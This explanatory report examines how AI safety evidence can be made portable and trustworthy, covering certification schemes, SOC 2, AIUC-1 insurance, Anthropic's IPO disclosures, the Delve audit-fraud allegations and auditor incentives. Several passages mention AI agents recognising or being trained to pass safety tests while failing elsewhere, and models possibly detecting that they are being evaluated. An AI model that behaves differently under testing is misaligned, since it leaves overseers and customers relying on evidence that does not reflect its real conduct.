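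Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the limit to level 2, except for products evaluated against a collaborative protection profile, a shared set of requirements and tests for one type of product. Under the old system vendors could write their own security claims, so two firewalls with the same level might have passed quite different evaluations. Evaluations at the higher levels also relied more on each laboratory's judgement, took longer and produced a great deal of paperwork. Members wanted comparable results that another laboratory could reproduce.

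Some European countries continued to recognise higher levels among themselves because they had closer arrangements for checking one another's certification bodies. Recognition therefore survived where the tests were specific enough to repeat or where the members had good reason to trust one another's judgement. Even then, recognition did not guarantee a sale. The US requires many of the security products in its national-security systems to meet profiles that its own certification body has approved, so for those products a foreign certificate without such a profile does not help the vendor.

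Coding agents could have a profile too, with an agreed definition of harmful requests, a marking guide and a limit on failures. A firewall built to pass a published test has the features the test checks for, but a developer could train an agent on published requests so that it passes the test and still fails on other harmful requests. An AI profile would therefore have to publish only the method for producing requests, and laboratories would have to keep the requests secret and keep replacing them. This would make it harder for another country to confirm that two laboratories ran equally difficult tests.

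### Objections to relying on the records

Businesses object that every jurisdiction will want something different. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that Illinois passed a law in July requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, while California does not require them. If an audit costs $1 million, a developer subject to incompatible rules in four jurisdictions would pay $4 million a year. If the other three jurisdictions accepted the first audit and each required only additional work costing 30% as much, the total would be $1.9 million.

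A single federal law would solve this within the United States, but it could also replace a strict state rule with a weak national one. Reuse clauses like California's are slower but let states keep their own standards. Europe is harder because the AI Act lets foreign assessors act as notified bodies only under an agreement between the EU and their country. Without one, a California IVO could at most supply evidence for a European assessment.

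The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature, arguing that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a registry without them would "breed distrust". According to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, answered that businesses "would not work without audited financial statements". That comparison shows why audits are useful but doesn't answer the Chamber's objection, since financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Until such standards exist, two registered auditors could use different methods on the same company and reach different conclusions, much as laboratories did under Common Criteria.

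Waiting for complete standards also has a drawback, because people learn which standards are needed by doing audits. SB 813 requires the state to convene safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to identify the needed standards. A reasonable compromise is to register auditors now but give their reports little legal weight until the standards are better, which is roughly what California has done.

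Another worry is that developers will aim only to meet the standard. If every audited product gets the same pass, a developer that goes beyond the minimum spends more and gains nothing. A version of SB 813 described in a California State Assembly analysis would have covered two kinds of audit, one for compliance with state law and one against an "advanced safety standard". The final law defines a covered audit only as a compliance audit. IVOs can still assess risks more broadly, but a developer has less reason to ask them to. Reporting the measured result as well as the pass would let careful developers stand out.

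Regulators may also lack the staff to check this evidence. Before lawmakers revised AB 1405, the agency estimated that running the scheme would cost $5–10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The estimate covered registering auditors and handling complaints, not repeating the audits. At the price Brundage and colleagues give for a moderate audit, the same money would pay for only five to ten a year.

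A small regulator could use software to check thousands of records for tampering and expiry, leaving its experts free to judge whether the tests were realistic. It could also rerun a few randomly chosen tests each year without warning.

Delegating the rest to auditors reduces the staff a regulator needs but leaves it dependent on people whom developers usually choose and pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would make them less dependent on developers. But a government body faces pressures too. Staff at the federal centre for AI testing, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer or foreign regulator that distrusts the centre's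 politics would want evidence it can check without relying on the centre's opinion.

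## Using the evidence with customers, insurers and investors

A hospital, an insurer or a pension fund usually can't order a company to produce evidence, as a regulator can, but it can refuse to pay until it has seen some. Business customers have done this to software vendors for years, often by asking for a SOC 2 report.

### How one SOC 2 report serves many buyers

For a SOC 2 report, an accountancy firm examines the controls a vendor uses to protect its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. The vendor pays for the audit and shows the report to customers, usually after they sign a confidentiality agreement.

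Suppose the coding agent's developer has 200 business customers, and each would spend $20,000 investigating the agent, for a total of $4 million. If the developer instead pays $60,000 for an audit and each customer spends $1,000 reading the report, the total is $260,000.

A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor tests samples and lists the failures, so a customer learns more than whether the vendor passed. But a sample with no failures can still be weak evidence. If the auditor picks 25 former employees and finds that the vendor closed all their accounts on time, this shows only that the failure rate is below about 11%, at 95% confidence.

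In December 2026 the hospital receives the developer's Type 2 report. A careful reading could go like this:

| What to check | What the hospital finds | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The auditor examined customer accounts but not the servers where the agent runs code | Ask for evidence about those servers |
| Suppliers | The report leaves out the cloud company that owns the servers | Ask for the cloud company's own report |
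| Dates | The audit covers January to June 2026 | Treat everything since July as unaudited |
| Changes since | The developer moved the agent to new servers in September | Ask which checks it repeated |
| Failures | Two of 25 former employees kept their access | Ask for proof of the fix |
| Auditor | The firm advertises fast, easy audits | Check its licence and its latest peer review |

Vendors often cover the months since the audit with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed. The vendor signs this letter itself, so for those months the hospital is again relying on the vendor's word.

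Who the auditor is matters because the vendor chooses and pays it. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. The allegations of fake compliance evidence against the start-up Delve raise the same concern in a more serious form.

The criteria are also general, and each vendor picks its own controls to meet them, so two vendors with clean reports may protect their customers quite differently. A buyer that doesn't read the reports won't notice the difference.

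SOC 2 is a good precedent for portable evidence, but it covers little of what makes an AI agent dangerous. A developer's SOC 2 report might show that only three engineers can change the safety filter, but it wouldn't show whether the filter stops malware or whether the agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in a web page (prompt injection).

### What the AI certificates examine

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, an accredited certification body checks whether a company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses them and reviews its own work. The company sets its own limits on acceptable risk, so a developer that carefully records its decision to accept a 5% failure rate could earn the certificate.

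The British Standards Institution (BSI) already certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and on 14 October 2026 it launched three more schemes (Biometric Update, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). One, a pilot, follows the EU's procedure for high-risk biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition. BSI is not yet a notified body under the AI Act, so a company that passes will be better prepared but won't have the formal certificate it needs to sell its system.

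The other two schemes are voluntary:

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The vendor's controls over customer data | A detailed report, in confidence |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI | A certificate with a stated scope |
| BSI performance assessment | A finished application built on a language model | Test results, strengths and areas for improvement |
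| BSI risk management assessment | How the developer controls the risks of one product | A certificate, a technical report and BSI's Mark of Trust |

The performance assessment is most similar to the coding agent's 299 refusals, because BSI measures what the application does, including correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity. A hospital that cares about malware or access to patient records would have to ask whether BSI had tested for them.

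BSI tests the application together with the organisation's own data, instructions and filters, which makes the result more relevant to that organisation but less portable. If the hospital connects the agent to its staff handbook and a bank connects it to its lending rules, the bank learns little from a test of the hospital's version.

BSI, which sells AI validation, cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. Their answers didn't commit them to spending any money. Only 28% knew which data sources their own companies used to train or run AI, which means many would struggle to judge whether a certificate's scope matched their needs.

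A customer that asks only "Are you certified?" lets the developer buy the cheapest certificate. The hospital would do better to name the property it cares about and require evidence of it in the purchase contract. The contract could also require the developer to send the results of every retest, warn the hospital before changing the safety filter, and refund the unused part of the fee if an auditor withdraws a report.

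### AIUC-1 and the insurance attached to it

AIUC-1 combines a certificate with insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up backed by venture capital, launched it in 2025 as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". For the coding agent it would work like this:

1. The developer chooses which agent to certify. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the developer also has a lot of say over which tools, data and settings the audit covers.
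2. The developer puts the controls in place. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, counts 51 requirements, each of which needs a written policy, a technical measure and a working procedure.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of simulated scenarios based on real incidents.
4. An outside auditor collects evidence about the controls and writes a report. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first firm authorised to do this.
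5. AIUC issues the certificate.
6. Insurers can then offer cover for harm the agent causes.
7. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns each year.

The quarterly retests improve on an annual certificate, but an agent that changes every week goes through 13 versions between retests. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also suggests checking what AIUC tested under safety and society, where a developer can satisfy some controls with documents alone.

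ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to put the insurance into use. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and that the results "proved the robustness" of the product. It doesn't give the number of attacks that succeeded.

Even a perfect score in 5,000 independent trials would only support a failure rate below 0.06%. ElevenLabs' customers run over three million voice agents, and if each handled one conversation, a failure rate of 0.06% would mean about 1,800 bad conversations. If AIUC divided its 5,000 scenarios evenly among the standard's six subjects (safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society), a perfect score would only support a failure rate below 0.36% for each subject. The scenarios are also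 designed to resemble known attacks, so they may be harder than ordinary conversations and still miss new kinds of attack.

ElevenLabs' customers write instructions for their own agents, so a buyer would need to know which configurations AIUC tested. The buyer should also ask who did the audit, because the announcement doesn't name an auditor. The announcement came eight days after Schellman became the first authorised auditor, although Schellman may have started work earlier.

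In August 2026 Lovable became the first coding agent platform with the certificate. Its users describe an app in ordinary language and the software writes it. About 80% have no technical background and are unlikely to spot a security flaw in the code, so their employers have good reason to want outside evidence. The controls include safe handling of passwords and keys, secure defaults for generated code, and running code in a sealed-off environment. Stan reports that customers are insured through Lloyd's of London against the failures the standard is meant to prevent. The launch was aimed at corporate purchasing departments.

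### Who loses money when a certified agent fails

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

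AIUC's founders reply that AIUC has a reason to be strict because it would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Most auditors couldn't give as good an answer. The arrangement also has a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers founded.

AIUC's incentive to test strictly depends on its share of the losses. Suppose AIUC charges $50,000 for a certificate and the agent's insurance costs $45,000 a year. A lenient tester passes a dangerous agent that will cause an average of $500,000 in claims a year. If AIUC carries all the risk, it loses $405,000 in the first year. If it takes 5% of the premium and 5% of the losses, and other insurers take the rest, it makes about $27,000. In this example, AIUC loses money by being lenient only if it carries more than about 11% of the risk.

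The announcements don't reveal how much of the risk the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) itself carries. Stan writes that the certifying body underwrites the risk, while AIUC credits "leading insurers" with offering the policy. Those insurers would presumably stop offering cover if certified agents kept producing claims, which gives AIUC another reason to be careful, though this pressure might take years to have an effect.

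Insurance also rewards AIUC only for preventing losses that the policy covers. A policy might pay when an agent gives a customer wrong information but exclude attacks on strangers' computers. AIUC would then have less financial incentive to make the certificate rigorous about the harms that matter most to the public.

### Whether certificates predict claims

Insurers could give developers a direct financial reason to produce good evidence. Suppose an insurer covers 100 coding agents. Ten are dangerous and will cause an average of $500,000 each in claims a year, while the other 90 will cause $20,000 each. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge each developer $68,000 a year to cover the claims. Suppose a test then catches half of the dangerous agents and passes all the others. The 95 that pass will cause an average of about $45,000 each in claims, so passing could lower a developer's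 premium by about $23,000 a year.

If the agents recognise the test and all 100 pass, the insurer should still charge $68,000. An insurer that gave the discount anyway would lose about $2.3 million a year, so insurers have a strong reason to find out whether the test predicts anything.

That requires claims data, but the ElevenLabs and Lovable announcements and Zeltser's review contain no figures for claims, premiums or extra sales. They show that insurers were willing to offer cover, but not whether certified agents fail less often or whether their developers pay less. Certification is also a condition of the AIUC-1 policy, so nobody can compare its price with and without certification.

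Useful data may take a long time to collect. If 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones led to a claim each year, an insurer would need to follow about 1,140 of each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Careful developers may also be more likely to seek certification, so the controls might not be the reason certified agents lead to fewer claims. This matters to a developer deciding whether the controls are worth their cost, but not to an insurer, who only needs the certificate to predict claims.

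National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The article compares AI with cyberattacks, which older policies often covered by accident until insurers wrote exclusions and started selling separate cover. Insurers are already drafting broad exclusions for AI, so a hospital should check its existing policies before assuming that a certified agent's insurance is extra protection.

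### What Anthropic told investors about its tests

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company has to describe the risks to its business, and it can face legal action if it misleads investors. An S-1 is therefore one of the few documents in which an AI developer has a strong reason to admit the limits of its evidence.

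Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One is that Claude could pass its flaws on to later models in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic also warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

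*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the filing, a draft of which Reuters had seen in September, described the models' possible awareness of being tested as a "significant limitation" on Anthropic's ability to assess their safety. Anthropic added that some abilities might be discovered only after a model had caused a serious incident. Customers should have this warning beside them when they read a launch announcement full of good test scores.

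The draft didn't give Anthropic's spending on safety research. Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. The figure covers only one week, chosen by the company, and outsiders still can't verify it because Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divides its computing power.

SEC staff can ask a company to support its business claims or say more about a risk, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains. They don't rerun its safety tests. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the document's accuracy.

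### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a company can reach it by building a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. A company can also reach it by making two years' normal progress in one year, if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration is likely. This doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it.

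Zinner compared successive versions of the S-1. Anthropic's position changed several times in just over two weeks:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration |
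| 9 November | Anthropic states that Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | It tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall pace. But an investor who read only the October version had out-of-date safety information 15 days later. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so an investor could learn of it from the amended filing sooner than a customer who relied on those pages.

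Financial information has a stricter timetable than safety tests. National Law Review notes that Anthropic's accounts for the period to 30 June would generally have become stale on 13 November, which is one reason the 2 November amendment added results to the end of September. Companies must correct a prospectus that has become seriously misleading, but no rule similar to the one for accounts gives a safety test a fixed expiry date.

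Allowing expectations to count makes sense for safety, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, and waiting for the trend could mean acting too late. But relying on expectations makes the decision harder to check. The filing leaves out which future models Anthropic has in mind and how much acceleration it expects. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss because of Anthropic's redactions.

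Investors had some outside evidence to compare with the filing. METR's assessment and its review of Anthropic's August risk report both came out two weeks before trading began. METR tentatively suggested that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review of its risk reports, and sets rules for how reviewers are chosen, what they can access and what they cover.

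An investor may read the same evidence quite differently from a regulator. In a close reading of Anthropic's S-1, thezvi describes AI that improves itself as the company's core business plan and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals without it. When a company with such a plan passes its own danger threshold, that is a sign both that the risks are growing and that the plan is working, so investors might well pay more for the company after learning of it.

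### The statement of 18 November

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety joined scientists, lawyers and technology leaders in signing the MisAnthropic Statement. They charge that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The signers include Nobel and Turing prize winners and Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of accelerating AI (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026).

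Critics also pointed to Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new policies. The Center for AI Safety has also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Settling that accusation takes more evidence.

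No test can settle the claim "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", because it is as vague as "our model is safe". The signatures still give investors some information, because people who disagree about how fast AI should advance agreed on this point. But an investor can't tell from a signature how much the signer knows about Anthropic's tests, and most signers had no more access to them than the investor did.

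### Did any price or contract depend on the evidence?

AIUC-1 provides the clearest case of a contract that depended on safety evidence, because ElevenLabs had to pass the AIUC-1 tests before it could get the insurance. The customer sees a certificate and perhaps a report, and has to trust AIUC for the rest.

Reuters, CBS News and thezvi describe no listing term that depended on outside evidence of safety. The buyers were also limited in how they could respond to such evidence. In October New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, asked Anthropic to delay its IPO until it addressed concerns about safety and governance. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reports that the funds had only about $7 million at stake, out of more than $325 billion. But some of their money follows stock indexes, and the comptroller's office told Daily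 Sabah (*Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*) that the funds would automatically become long-term investors once Anthropic joined the index.

A fund that has to hold the shares could still use its votes to demand better evidence. At Anthropic, though, the founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A separate trust elects most of the directors, but thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

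The clearest change in Anthropic's valuation before the sale followed financial news. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang) reports that some investors cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company shared financial details at an investor event. The shares went on sale at about $1.5 trillion. On 19 November, a day after the critics' statement and two weeks after METR's report, the company closed its first day of trading at $1.75 trillion (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). This doesn't prove that investors ignored the safety evidence, since the valuation might have risen further without it.

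The market's reaction to Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is no easier to interpret. The company said it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose about 7% that morning. But index funds also had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, and Anthropic's S-1 had already mentioned a delay of more than a month.

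Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can confirm the new one. Anthropic could make the schedule change fairly easy to check by giving METR its training schedule in advance. METR could later compare it with records of computing use. The claim that the extra weeks made the model safer would be much harder to check.

Investors might ignore some risks even with perfect evidence. thezvi observes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor gains nothing by avoiding Anthropic for that reason, because every other investment would be worthless too. Share prices can reflect only risks that leave investors alive, such as lawsuits, lost customers or the government shutting the company down.

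Evidence about those dangers could be very valuable. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a shutdown halves Anthropic's value. That risk should lower the value of a $1.75 trillion company by 1%, or $17.5 billion. Evidence that justified cutting the estimate to 1% would be worth almost $9 billion to shareholders, thousands of times the cost of a moderate audit. But nobody could detect the resulting half-percent change in the share price on a day when the shares move by 7%, so investors could be rewarding good evidence without anyone being able to tell.

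A bond could visibly reward a developer for publishing safety evidence. Some companies already issue bonds whose interest rate rises if they miss an environmental target. An AI developer could borrow $10 billion and agree to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point if it failed to publish an independent audit each year, or if the auditor reported that redactions had hidden evidence important to its conclusions. Either failure would cost the developer $25 million a year, enough to pay for about 25 moderate audits. Because a favorable report would save the developer that much, the lenders would want to choose the auditor themselves.

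## Detecting and punishing false evidence

A developer that saves $25 million a year by getting a favourable audit has a strong reason to get one dishonestly. The coding agent's developer has a similar reason if the hospital will buy only an agent with a clean record. It could mislead the hospital in four ways:

| What is wrong with the record | Example | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| It is forged | Nobody sent the 299 requests | A rerun gives different results, or the test logs are missing or have impossible dates |
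| It is selective | The developer ran the test 14 times and reported the one clean run | Computing records show more runs than the report does |
| The auditor was lenient | The testing firm counted half-written malware as a refusal | A second firm marks the same replies and finds failures |
| It is true but irrelevant | The firm tested an agent with no network access, and the hospital's agent has it | The test conditions don't match the hospital's system |

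The hospital can catch an irrelevant record by itself, because it needs only the record and a description of its own system. Someone has to see the developer's files to catch a forged or selective record. A valid signature shows only that the testing firm issued the record and that nobody else has altered it.

Leniency is easier to spot across many records than in one. Mondaq advises buyers to be suspicious when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents. If an honest audit has a 5% chance of recording a failure, 100 honest audits in a row should all come back clean only about 0.6% of the time. A hospital that sees a single report can't do this calculation.

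### The accusations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. It promised that AI agents would do in days what usually takes weeks or months. *The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's report for the business magazine Inc., puts its valuation at $300 million. In January 2026 the company claimed to have more than 1,000 customers.

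In December 2025 a few hundred Delve customers received an anonymous email saying that their audit reports were fraudulent and had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak but assured customers that their reports were still valid. On 18 March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who worked for one of those customers, published *Delve* (2026), an article accusing the company of producing fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions itself. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, the investigation found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, even in their grammatical errors.

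| Allegation | Delve's reply | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The reports were copies with the company's name and logo changed | Most platforms offer a fixed set of controls, so reports overlap | Comparing what each auditor tested and found |
| Draft reports contained conclusions before customers had submitted evidence | Its templates are only starting points | The dates in the drafts and the upload records |
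| The auditors were "certification mills" that approved whatever they received | Customers can choose their own auditor or an accredited one from its network | The auditors' working papers |
| Customers could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened | Customers are responsible for reviewing and changing their materials | Asking the directors |

Delve's reply could explain why hundreds of reports list the same controls. It doesn't explain as well why reports give identical accounts of what an auditor found, since different companies should have different faults. The allegation that conclusions were written before the evidence existed would be the easiest to settle, because no auditor could have reached them yet.

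There are also reasons to be cautious about the accuser. Sherry notes speculation that the writer has ties to a competitor. DeepDelver admits that the writer's own employer adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, and closed deals while Delve's website credited it with security measures it didn't have. If that is true, the employer misled its customers too.

Delve's founders denied the accusations in a video on 3 April, calling them a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which one founder described as parting ways. When Wispr Flow, a Delve customer, checked its own security, it found gaps between its policies and its practice. That fits the allegations, but a company can have such gaps without forgery. Neither The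 Tech nor Sherry reports a charge, a court judgment or a regulator's finding against Delve, so the fraud remains an allegation.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) has responded to the general problem without naming Delve. Other firms inspect American audit firms' work through peer review. In May 2026, the institute told reviewers that checking one SOC 2 audit per firm is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If an audit firm seems to work implausibly fast, the reviewer may now select about five audits and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The institute also planned to contact reviewers of SOC 2 firms early, from 1 June.

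Five audits are usually enough to catch a firm that copies half of its reports, because the sample has an 81% chance of including at least two copies, which the reviewer could then match. If the firm copies one in five, the chance is only 26%.

A public log of digests wouldn't reveal this kind of copying, because changing the company's name in a report changes its whole digest. Someone has to compare the full texts. SOC 2 reports are usually confidential, so few people outside the audit firms and the software company could do that before the leak. A regulator that received every report in confidence could compare them automatically.

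The price might also have made customers suspicious. DeepDelver describes an opening offer of $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, which fell to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor. The lower price also included a second certificate and 200 hours of attempts to break into the customer's systems. Even if everything else were free, that would be $30 an hour for skilled security work. The writer's employer signed anyway, partly because Delve had well-known customers. Each customer that signs for this reason makes the next one more confident, without anybody checking the work.

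### How a company shops for an auditor

A company that can find an auditor who will say what it wants doesn't have to forge evidence. Before 2008, banks packaged loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. The policy analyst Keller Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that when an agency's analyst wouldn't give a package the top grade, AAA, banks went to a more compliant competitor. A strict agency lost business immediately, while a lenient one faced penalties only years later, and they were never large enough to threaten its survival.

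*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that support this account. One found that a rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

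Shopping for an auditor can mislead buyers even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of three auditors independently has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous agent by mistake. A developer that tries them in turn until one passes the agent has a 27% chance of succeeding. The hospital would see the honest report from the auditor that passed the agent, but not any earlier failures. Auditors could prevent this by publicly registering each audit when it begins, so that buyers could see any audit left without a published result or explanation.

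Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, analyse the choice of certifier as a three-stage game. A product's owner picks a certifier, the certifier studies the product and may demand changes, and users decide whether to buy. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval persuades more buyers.

Suppose the hospital knows only that an agent is worth between $0 and $200,000 a year, with every value equally likely. The developer charges $130,000, so the hospital won't buy at the average value of $100,000. Here is how three certifiers would change that:

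| The certifier rejects agents worth less than | Share approved | Average worth if approved | Does the hospital buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 90% | $110,000 | No |
| $60,000 | 70% | $130,000 | Yes, just |
| $100,000 | 50% | $150,000 | Yes |

The developer does best with the middle certifier, the most lenient one that still convinces the hospital. Suppose a developer with a better reputation sells agents worth between $20,000 and $220,000 at the same price. It needs a certifier that rejects only agents worth less than $40,000, and 90% of its agents would pass. Lerner and Tirole find the same pattern in their model, where owners of more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users.

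The hospital in this example breaks even on average because it knows how lenient the certifier is. If it believed the certifier rejected everything below $60,000 when the certifier actually approved everyone, it would lose $30,000 a year on average. Shopping therefore does the most damage when buyers can't tell strict auditors from lenient ones. Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation sometimes can't improve on private choices and that partial regulation can make things worse. That conclusion is less reassuring for AI, because many of the people an unsafe system could harm never chose to use it.

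### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem in Gujarat, an Indian state where heavily polluting factories must have an annual environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. The rules already included many of the usual safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

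These safeguards hadn't worked. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't choose another.
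2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that this could happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

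Near the end of the study, the researchers also made unannounced checks at factories under the old system, without warning the factories' auditors that they might. In 29% of audits there, the auditors had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would look compliant without attracting attention. An unusually large number of results just inside a limit is a warning sign in AI testing too.

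Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the pollution readings they reported were 50–70% higher. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one. The false reports therefore came largely from the incentives, not just from a few dishonest firms.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which included closure and cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest audit.

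The researchers introduced the four parts together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Their cost estimates suggest that higher pay alone would not have been enough. Auditors in the new system received about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more than skipping it. Without checks, an auditor who cared only about money could have kept the extra fee and continued to invent readings. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

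### What carries over to a few large developers

The Gujarat results weaken the case for relying on a register of approved auditors, because all the auditors who filed the false reports were certified.

Randomly assigning auditors is harder to copy in AI. Gujarat's experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, while only a few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and some of them already have ties to the developers. A fund could instead randomly assign each developer's claims to different teams. If Anthropic or OpenAI made 200 checkable claims a year, the fund could give each claim to one of several teams and have a different team recheck 40 of them without warning.

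Each client also matters more in a small market. A Gujarati audit team with the maximum of 15 factories loses about 7% of its clients if it offends one, while an AI evaluator with three clients loses a third. Paying evaluators from a central fund would remove the developer's control over their income but not over their access. METR takes no payment for its assessments but still needs developers to give it access. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." The law or a contract would therefore have to guarantee access as well as payment.

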